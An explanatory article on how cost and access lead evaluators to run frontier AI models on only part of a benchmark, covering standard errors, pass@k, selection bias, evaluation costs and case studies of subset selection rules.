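# Partial benchmark runs of frontier AI models: how cost and access decide what is tested, and how this biases reported capability

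## What does a score on part of a benchmark measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems for testing AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or problem is a task, one run of a model on one task is an attempt, and the share of tasks that the model solves is its solve rate. The strongest models are expensive to run and sometimes closed to outsiders, so evaluators (the laboratories, government institutes and academic groups that carry out these tests) often do a partial benchmark run, testing a model on only some of the tasks. The solve rate they report for those tasks may or may not be close to the rate on the whole benchmark.

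Benchmark results have shaped AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes the first speech-to-text benchmark run by the US defense research agency DARPA, in 1987. The most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and this result contributed to a long slump in interest and funding. Interest revived in 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark.

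OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for example, describes a current benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, each based on a real problem report, since resolved, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The task counts as solved only if the change passes two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

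A solve rate is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, solved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. With the same supporting software, it solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

Most of the models tested are large language models, which read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, links this extra computation to recent gains in mathematics, coding and science. The intermediate steps often take many more tokens than the answer, and every token costs money.

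Users can usually turn the amount of reasoning up or down. More of it generally improves performance and raises the cost, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to report the setting alongside the result. (The Network is a body of nine countries and the European Union that works on testing methods.)

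An agent is an AI system that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the result. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. The scaffold's quality can matter as much as the model's. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection from SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Solve rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same rules, including the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and any limit on tokens, money or time.

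### Subset score, full score and ability

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* of the *N* tasks in a benchmark. The coverage of the run is the fraction *f* = *n*/*N*. The subset score is the model's solve rate on those *n* tasks, and the full score is the solve rate it would have on all *N* under the same rules. The error of a partial run is the subset score minus the full score. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well small subsets stand in for whole benchmarks, defines the error the same way.

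Most readers of a benchmark result want to know about the ability the benchmark is meant to indicate, not just the full score. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS lab, describes a model that has answered 430 of 500 questions. Generalizing from this to similar questions is a much smaller step than generalizing to "strong reasoning ability", which also covers other wordings, other formats and the conditions of real use. The larger step can fail, as in the chapter's example of a coding benchmark whose makers copied the tasks from a popular tutorial site. If the top models are the ones that trained on that site, their scores are perfectly repeatable but measure memory, and estimating the scores more precisely would not show how well the models can code.

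*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark includes only some of the questions in that wider set. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak.

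A model's score on a full benchmark may not reflect its ability more widely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and examined how the tasks were chosen. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any part of the set, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% used whatever data was easily available. Even a well-chosen set can mislead about practical use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because real work is messier than the tests.

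Partial runs mainly raise the problem of estimating the full score from the subset score. This is easier than inferring ability from the full score, because the full score has a definite value that anyone with enough money and access could find by running the missing tasks. The evaluator also has a complete list of the tasks and can sample from it at random, whereas no one has a list of all possible reasoning problems. But even an error-free estimate of the full score would not reduce the doubts about how well that score measures ability.

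### Random error

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 300 are easy and 200 are hard for a certain model. The model solves 80% of the easy tasks (240) and 30% of the hard ones (60), so its full score is 300 out of 500, or 60%. SWE-bench Verified also has 500 tasks, but the split here is invented. According to SWE-bench Verified's own labels, 196 of its tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour.

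Suppose an evaluator who knows none of this draws 100 of the 500 tasks at random and runs only those. On average, the sample contains 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and the model scores 60%. Any single sample will differ somewhat. With 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, for example, the expected score would be about 65%. This is random error, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

The usual measure of random error is the standard error, the typical distance between the subset score and the full score over many repeated draws. For a solve rate *p*, with *n* tasks drawn at random from *N* and no task drawn twice, it is

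standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) )

The left-hand part, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, shrinks as the evaluator runs more tasks. The right-hand part, the finite-population correction, accounts for the benchmark having a limited number of tasks. Each task run leaves one fewer unknown, so the correction reaches zero when the evaluator has run them all. With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 100 and *N* = 500, the left-hand part alone gives an error of 4.9 percentage points, and the whole formula gives about 4.4. In practice the evaluator does not know *p* and uses the subset score instead.

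About 95% of random draws of 100 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the full score, which here means between roughly 51% and 69%. Two evaluators could each draw 100 tasks at random, test the same model and publish figures ten points apart.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula without the correction because it treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar tasks and estimates the solve rate on that supply. The table compares the two targets for the 500-task example.

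| Tasks run | Coverage | Standard error for the full score | Standard error for an unlimited supply of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 6.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 20% | 4.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 250 | 50% | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 400 | 80% | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 100% | 0 | 2.2 points |

The choice of target hardly matters at low coverage but matters a great deal at high coverage. An evaluator who ran 400 tasks and left out the correction would report more than twice the real uncertainty about the full score.

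The formula assumes that the evaluator draws tasks one by one. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions on one passage, and an evaluator who draws whole groups gets less information than the number of tasks suggests. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. When the evaluator draws whole groups, the correction applies to the groups rather than to individual tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) finds that the correction then matters whenever the evaluator takes a sizeable share of the available sources, as is usual for benchmarks built from tens of sources rather than thousands.

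How large is random error on real benchmarks? Ling and colleagues compared random subsets with complete results on 70 of them. With a fifth of the tasks, the average miss was 2.1 points on text benchmarks, 2.0 on benchmarks that combine text with other media, and 3.7 on benchmarks for agents. With only 2% of the tasks the misses grew to 7.4, 6.9 and 13.3 points. (A standard error of 4.4 points corresponds to an average miss of about 3.5, so the invented example is close to the agent figure.)

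Most of the draws did better than the average suggests, and a few did much worse. This is because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, perhaps because they share designs and training data. A draw that happens to be easy is easy for nearly all of them, so testing more models on it does not remove the error. The same overlap makes a comparison between two models on the same tasks safer than a single score, since much of the error affects both models and cancels when their scores are subtracted.

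### One attempt or several

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. The 500-task example assumes one attempt per task and treats each outcome as fixed. Evaluators who can afford it make several attempts at each task and have to decide how to combine the results.

Averaging repeated attempts at each task still estimates the single-attempt solve rate, with less noise. In a worked example by Miller, where task difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the set. Running 100 tasks from a 500-task benchmark five times each takes as many attempts as running the whole benchmark once, but still covers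 only 20% of the tasks.

The other common way is to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is pass@*k*: the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With *k* = 1 it is the ordinary solve rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate it. The evaluator makes *m* attempts at each task, with *m* at least as large as *k*, counts the successes *c*, and averages the following quantity over the tasks:

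1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts chosen at random from the *m* attempts are all failures. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass@1 on that task is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

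Pass@*k* can be much higher than pass@1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Pass@*k* is suitable when something can easily check the answers and pick out a good one, but it is far too high as an estimate of what a user gets from a single try. Pass@*k* is a type of union score, which counts a task as solved if the model, or any of several models or settings, solved it at least once.

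### Selection bias

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random. Suppose that the evaluator in the 500-task example runs only easy tasks, perhaps because they finish quickly. The subset score will be near 80% after 100 of them and exactly 80% after all 300, but the full score will still be 60%. The 20-point gap is selection bias, the expected difference between subset score and full score caused by the selection rule. The selection rule is whatever procedure, deliberate or accidental, decided which tasks to run and count. Running more tasks under the same rule reduces random error but need not reduce selection bias, which the error bar does not include. An evaluator who put the 100 easy results into the formula would report 80% plus or minus about 7 points, a range that excludes the full score of 60%.

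A rule for choosing tasks can be far from random without biasing the score, if the tasks it leaves out are as hard for the model as the ones it keeps. There is little settled guidance on how to choose, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which tasks evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. At 20% coverage of a 500-task benchmark, 400 tasks have no result. What matters most is whether those tasks resemble the 100 that were run, and the subset score alone cannot show this.

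## Why is it so expensive to run a frontier model on a whole benchmark?

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Outside evaluators usually reach them over the internet, while the models run on the developer's computers, and the developer charges for every token. The cost of running a benchmark is therefore roughly

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + machines

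Grading the answers adds to the cost of a run and often requires another language model. The computers on which an agent runs programs or experiments during a task also add to the cost.

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an evaluator makes three attempts at each of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and the model writes a million tokens per attempt, the output totals 1.5 billion tokens and costs $60,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives the output price of Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 as $25 per million tokens, which would bring the cost of the same run to $37,500.

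These totals leave out the cost of input tokens, grading and machines. They also assume a million output tokens per attempt, which suits long agent tasks, but a short question takes far fewer. At a million output tokens per attempt, an evaluator with $4,000 to spend on Fable 5.2 could run only 100 of the 500 tasks, once each.

### How reasoning models raised the cost

Some runs were expensive before reasoning models existed. In 2022 Stanford researchers released HELM, a collection of 42 tests for language models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, running commercial models through HELM cost between $85 and $10,926 per model.

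Reasoning models made high costs common. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what the testing company Artificial Analysis spent on a set of seven popular benchmarks in 2025. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, generated more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test. GPT-4o, which does not reason in explicit steps, generated about 5.5 million and cost $109. Testing o1 was about 25 times as expensive because it generated about eight times as many tokens and the cost per token generated was about three times as high. Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or less than $30 each.

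Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* and The Decoder reported what it cost to run later models on the whole index.

| Reported | Model | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (seven benchmarks) | GPT-4o | $109 |
| 2025 (seven benchmarks) | o1 | $2,767 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | $859 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,498 |
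| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | $2,322 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $4,970 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 |

The company changed the benchmarks over this period, so the table mixes the effect of new models with the effect of new tasks. It also shows that neither the number of tokens nor the price per token is enough on its own to predict the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 wrote 81 million, yet Opus cost more because its tokens were more expensive. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the cost per task rose by only about 60%, because the new model used fewer tokens.

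The current index, version 5, dates from October 2026 and has nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis lists 5,156 tasks in them, which take 6,252 attempts because some are repeated. The company asks each of 3,000 factual questions once, but runs each of 66 computer-terminal tasks three times and each of 40 physics problems five times. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at their highest reasoning settings, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 $10.04, GPT-6 Astra $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task, but its index score fell from 58 to 35.

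These figures are weighted averages, in which each benchmark counts according to its share of the index. Short questions make up 4,000 of the tasks but carry only a quarter of the weight, so a few hundred long agent tasks largely determine the average. Multiplying the figures by 5,156 would therefore greatly overstate the total. The total number of tokens is a better guide. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* records 54.3 million output tokens for the whole index at the highest setting, which cost about $2,700 at $50 per million, excluding input. At the lowest setting, the model wrote 10.3 million output tokens, which cost about $500.

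### Agents and their scaffolds

The best public accounts of what agents cost to run come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many agents under common rules. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt.

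Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that general-purpose assistants must answer by searching the web and using other tools, a full run cost $7.80 with the cheapest agent on the leaderboard and $2,829 with the most expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later copy of HAL's data, puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks at roughly $800.

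Part of the range comes from the models, whose token prices can differ a hundredfold, and part comes from the scaffold. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the scaffold has to send it the instructions and the record of what has happened so far. The total amount the model reads therefore grows much faster than the record. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 9.9 million tokens in total. At $8 per million, this reading costs $79 per attempt at a task. An agent that takes 200 steps reads about four times as much.

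Developers offer a large discount, called caching, on text the model has recently processed. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread cached text with Fable 5.2, which would reduce the $79 to about $2, plus a charge for storing the text. The discount generally applies only if the beginning of the record stays exactly the same, so running a scaffold that keeps rewriting it costs full price. (The $2,829 for GAIA doesn't include the caching discount.) Scaffolds also differ in how many steps they allow, how much of a web page they pass on, whether they shorten old material, and whether they make extra calls to plan or check the work.

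These choices can affect cost more than the model's prices do. The Hugging Face article cites Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent setups, in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold. It also reports two results on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 website tasks. The Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 solved 42% for $171. Because both the model and the scaffold differed, these results cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in cost. They do show that an evaluator cannot usefully budget for the benchmark before choosing a scaffold.

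### Grading, machines and repeats

The last two terms of the formula are small for many benchmarks, since a program can check a short answer for almost nothing, but not for PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* breaks down the cost for an agent using o1. The agent's tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A cheaper model, o3-mini, then grades the work against thousands of separate criteria for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Twelve hours on a rented graphics processor add about $18 per paper. The article rounds the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt.

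Renting hardware is a major expense on MLE-bench. Its 75 tasks are past data science competitions, and the agent gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each one. At $1.50 an hour, the 1,800 hours of rental cost $2,700, regardless of the price of tokens. This is about half of the roughly $5,500 that one attempt at every task costs with OpenAI's o1-preview.

All of these figures are for a single attempt per task. Agents are inconsistent, so there is a strong case for running each task several times. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the article reports that performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. Running every task eight times would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to about $76,000. An evaluator whose budget covers only one attempt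 at every task could make eight attempts at only an eighth of the tasks.

### Why falling prices do not solve the problem

Testing the newest models remains expensive, even though the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a score that costs $10,000 to reach today would cost about $770 in a year.

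The cost of reaching a given score falls largely because newer, cheaper models reach it. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the index score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This helps someone who wants to use a model of that quality, but an evaluator who wants to know which tasks GPT-6 Astra itself can solve still has to run GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still charging the launch price for that model after its successor came out.

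*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and heavier reasoning have offset the fall in prices at the frontier, and in some cases more than offset it. Benchmarks also get harder as models improve. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of 70 physics problems from its index because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts, and it added new coding and research tasks for agents. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task on the index rose from $3.26 in September 2026 to $6.24 on version 5 in October, and Fable 5.1's rose from $7.63 to $13.04. The benchmarks and their weights changed over that period, while both models' token prices stayed the same.

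Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that waiting until tests are cheap would defeat their purpose. In Cottier's data, the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so a capability that only an expensive model has today will soon be available to many people at low cost. Evaluators who want to warn of its effects have to test it while it is still expensive. Cottier estimates that doing this thoroughly and on time costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

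The talk does not break down that estimate, and Cottier is unsure whether prices will keep falling so fast. But the HAL figures make the estimate plausible. With eight attempts per task, nine benchmarks would cost about $36,000 per model, so an evaluator who tested 30 new models or versions a year would spend more than $1 million. Longer tasks or more expensive models would raise the total.

### Who can afford to check the results

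Developers can afford to run these tests. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $76,000 test is a minor expense. A developer testing its own model also pays for the computing rather than the published price. But startups and academic groups already had difficulty reproducing developers' results in 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, and the Hugging Face article reports the same problem for government AI safety institutes and journalists. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts per task, would cost more than $150,000.

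Cost is a much bigger problem for some tests than for others. A university group can still afford to ask a frontier model a thousand short questions, and cheaper models cost little to test on almost anything. Outsiders struggle to pay for long agent tasks run several times on the most capable models at their highest settings. Much of the evidence about what AI agents can do in practice comes from such tests.

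An outsider who can't afford a full evaluation can run fewer tasks, make fewer attempts, lower the reasoning setting or use a cheaper scaffold, but any of these makes the result harder to compare with the developer's. Suppose a laboratory reports 70% on a whole benchmark and a university group gets 60% on a fifth of it with another scaffold. The laboratory may have overstated its result, or the group may have drawn harder tasks or used a worse scaffold, and the cheaper run is often not enough to tell which.

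Evaluators could save money by sharing the results they have already paid for. A laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and most publish only a single percentage. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for evaluation results and a public repository to hold them. The project supplies software that converts records from several widely used testing programs to this format, and dozens of contributors have added results.

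Detailed records help evaluators find faults and interpret partial runs, as well as avoid repeat runs. Kapoor and Stroebl published all of HAL's agent logs. The HAL team analyzed its logs and found that one scaffold for τ-bench leaked data, and it removed that scaffold in December 2025. Anyone with the logs can look for such faults without paying for new attempts. Task-level results from earlier models also show which tasks are hard, which helps an evaluator judge whether a partial run covered an unusually easy set.

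The Hugging Face article, whose authors use the Every Eval Ever format, claims that sharing results from the costly benchmarks so that each is used twice would save more money than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim looks too strong for agents, since the article credits one method of choosing fewer tasks with savings of 2 to 3.5 times.

Sharing results also helps least where costs are highest, because a new model has no earlier results to reuse. Someone, often the developer, has to pay for the first complete run. Results from one scaffold and reasoning setting cannot replace a run that uses a different scaffold or setting. Results on private benchmarks are harder to share because the owners keep the tasks secret to stop developers from training models on them. Tests with private tasks or answers make up 60% of the current Artificial Analysis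 index. The owners could publish which tasks each model solved, identified only by number, but releasing full logs would reveal the tasks.

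## How do cost and access decide which tasks are run?

An evaluator who cannot run a whole benchmark uses a selection rule to choose which tasks to run. The rule gives each task an inclusion probability, the chance that the evaluator runs it. If this probability is the same for every task, the score on the chosen tasks has no selection bias, however few there are.

An evaluator who chooses tasks after seeing some results can pick ones that favor a particular conclusion, even unintentionally. Fixing the selection rule in advance prevents this, but the rule can still favor easy or hard tasks. The table compares eight rules by whether they prevent choosing tasks after seeing results and whether they favor easy or hard tasks.

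| Rule | Example | Tasks run | Stated reason | Fixed before any results? | Can depend on difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,400 of 6,696 | Cost | Yes | No |
| Subset matched on difficulty | BitTokens (arithmetic) | 500 of 10,000 per type | Cost | Yes | Only if the measure of difficulty is poor |
| Equal number per category | SWE-bench Pro (software) | 44 of 731 | Cost | Yes | Yes, if large and small categories differ |
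| First tasks in the file | FACTS Grounding (questions on documents) | 100 or 500 of 860 | Reproducibility | Yes | Yes, if the order does |
| Ready-made short version | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 of 500 | Disk space | Yes | Its maker tried to prevent it |
| Text only | LabBench (biology) | 3 of 8 categories | The rest need images or outside documents | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks that other models failed | MaterialFigBENCH (materials science) | 35 of 137 | Other models mostly failed them | No | Yes, by design |
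| Tasks that the model finishes | Leipzig benchmark (mathematics) | 59 of 100 | The model gave no answer to the rest | No | Yes |

### Random and matched subsets

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines ten science benchmarks into a suite called SciReas. It uses 200 randomly chosen tasks from each of seven MMLU-Pro subjects, which have 6,696 tasks in total. This and similar cuts to three other benchmarks reduced the suite from 29,604 tasks to 15,567, and the cost of testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, from $3,600 to $1,500. Submitting the tasks in batches, for which providers charge less, would reduce the cost to $730.

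They then compared scores on the smaller set with complete MMLU-Pro scores and found an average correlation of 0.92 over 30 repeated draws. They also report an average 95% confidence interval of ±0.15 points for nine frontier models, which is too narrow for a single draw. With 1,400 tasks drawn from 6,696 and a solve rate of 86%, the interval should be about ±1.6 points. The reported figure may describe the average of many draws. Six frontier models at high reasoning settings scored between 85.0% and 88.6% on the subset, so another draw could easily reorder the ones in the middle.

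A random subset of a benchmark can happen to be easier or harder than the whole, so one precaution is to check that both have the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) made this check when testing their number format, BitTokens, in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They had 10,000 test problems for each of nine types of calculation, from sorting numbers to finding standard deviations, but gave frontier models only 500 of each because of the cost. Reasoning models write a lot when they do arithmetic without a calculator, and GPT-5 used about 28,000 tokens per exponentiation problem. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5's average token counts imply a cost of about $410 for 500 problems of each type and $8,200 for 10,000 of each.

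The 500 problems had the same spread of difficulty as the full set, according to a measure based mostly on the digits in each calculation. This check is only as reliable as the measure, and Kreitner and colleagues say difficulty is much harder to define for exponentiation and standard deviations, which a model can compute in many ways. They also found that scores had stopped changing by 500 problems. This shows that random error is small, but scores on a biased subset would also stop changing, at the wrong value.

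### A few tasks from each category

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning settings of eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They ran three benchmarks in full but cut SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, to 44 tasks to stay within budget. They sorted the tasks in each of its 11 software projects by ID and took four evenly spaced tasks from each project. The resulting sample was 6% of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. These tasks still accounted for $4,081 of the $7,474 spent on running the models. At the same cost per task, all 731 would have cost about $68,000.

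Picking tasks at even intervals by ID works much like a random draw unless the order of the IDs is related to difficulty. Picking the same number from every project is riskier, because projects differ in size. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 100 tasks in one project and 30% of the 20 tasks in another. Its full score is 86 out of 120, or 72%. Four tasks from each project would give 55% on average, because each task in the small project has a 20% chance of being picked and each task in the large one only 4%. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each project's solve rate by its number of tasks, although a rate based on four tasks is very rough.

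MMLU-Pro in SciReas does not have this problem, because Li and colleagues report the average of the seven subject scores, not the share of all tasks solved. Sun and colleagues report the unweighted share of the 44 tasks solved. They mostly compare settings of one model on the same tasks, so the choice of tasks matters less than it would for a leaderboard. But random error is still large. At its highest tested setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 87%.

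Sun and colleagues also followed SWE-bench Pro's existing scoring rule, which counts a correct solution as a failure if the attempt cost more than $5. This rule affects hard tasks and expensive models most. They skipped the "max" reasoning setting for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because of its price, but used it for several open-weight models. A comparison of best scores may therefore understate what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can do.

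### The first tasks in the file

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it has been given. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) is a company's report on its own small model. It used the first 100 of the 860 public tasks for frontier models and the first 500 for models the company had trained further. It took tasks from the start of the file so that anyone could repeat the test without a list of task numbers. A published list of randomly drawn tasks would be almost as easy to use and would not depend on the order of the file.

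The order of tasks can affect the score from a partial run. The company's model scored about 10 points lower on tasks 151–200 than on the first 150, so stopping at 150 instead of 200 would have raised its score by about 2.5 points. Later tasks are not necessarily harder in general, and Yaron and colleagues give some evidence that the first 100 are typical. GPT-4o scored 78.0% on them and about 79% on the official leaderboard, which uses the whole benchmark, and other models came similarly close. But the standard error with 100 tasks is about 4 points, so a modest bias is still possible.

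Using two subset sizes also makes it easy to mix up baselines. Yaron and colleagues report that a special prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 11.8 points, to 85.3% on the first 100 tasks. This implies a baseline of 73.5%, which is their score for the first 500 tasks. The gain would be 7.3 points over their 78.0% baseline for the first 100, although a different panel of AI judges graded that earlier run.

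### Ready-made short versions

An evaluator can also use a shorter version of a benchmark that someone else has prepared. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and takes up far less disk space. Its maker chose the tasks to resemble the full set in difficulty and in how well models had done on them. Different groups can compare their results because they all run the same 50 tasks, and no evaluator can pick tasks to suit a favored model. But if those tasks are easier for new models than the full set is, every group will score those models too high, and repeating the test will not reveal the error.

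A shortened version of a benchmark can keep every task and still change what the score measures. PaperBench Code-Dev keeps all 20 papers in PaperBench but grades only the code the agent writes, skipping the expensive step of running it to see whether it reproduces the paper's results. Its score cannot substitute for a PaperBench score, because writing plausible code is easier than reproducing a result.

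### Tasks chosen from other models' results

For *MaterialFigBENCH*, Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) adapted 137 materials science textbook problems that require the model to read a figure. They ran seven ChatGPT models on all 137 but gave o3 and o4-mini-high only the first 35, which other models had mostly failed. Of these, o3 solved 10 (29%) and o4-mini-high solved 11 (31%).

These figures almost certainly underestimate the full score. Yoshitake and colleagues correctly compared them with other models' results on the same 35 tasks. The seven complete runs make it possible to measure the error this selection rule causes.

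| ChatGPT model | Solved, first 35 tasks | Solved, all 137 tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| o1 | 29% | 44% | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 17% | 34% | 17 points |
| o3-mini-high | 17% | 34% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 41% | 15 points |
| GPT-5 auto | 34% | 48% | 14 points |
| GPT-5 thinking | 29% | 55% | 27 points |

The subset score understates every model's full-set score, but by different amounts. GPT-5 auto solved 12 of the 35 subset tasks and GPT-5 thinking solved 10, but on the full set GPT-5 auto solved 66 and GPT-5 thinking solved 76. The older o1 tied with GPT-5 thinking on the subset and solved 16 fewer tasks overall. Yoshitake and colleagues conclude that o3 and o4-mini-high performed about as well as o1 on the 35 tasks and call this disappointing. That comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence about the other 102 tasks. If the gap between o3's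 subset and full-set scores was within the range in the table, its full-set score would be between 41% and 56%.

Li and colleagues used a more elaborate rule of this kind to build SciReas-Pro, a set of 1,260 tasks meant to require reasoning. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on all of SciReas at low and high reasoning settings and kept the tasks that at least one model failed at the low setting but solved at the high one. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 3 points on all of SciReas and by 12 points on SciReas-Pro.

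Some of the larger gain may come from the selection rule, which keeps tasks that a model solves only at the higher setting but does nothing to keep those it solves only at the lower one. Sun and colleagues found that such losses are common. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and lost eight. On the five new tasks alone, the higher setting would score 100%, though it did worse overall. Some of these changes are luck, since they ran each task only once per setting.

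Luck in o3-mini's and o4-mini's results cannot explain GPT-5's 12-point gain, because GPT-5's results were not used to choose the tasks. In a sample of the failures, 90% were attributed to too little reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The tasks in SciReas-Pro therefore probably do need more reasoning than the rest, as intended, but the 3-point figure is the one to use for how much extra reasoning helps on science questions in general.

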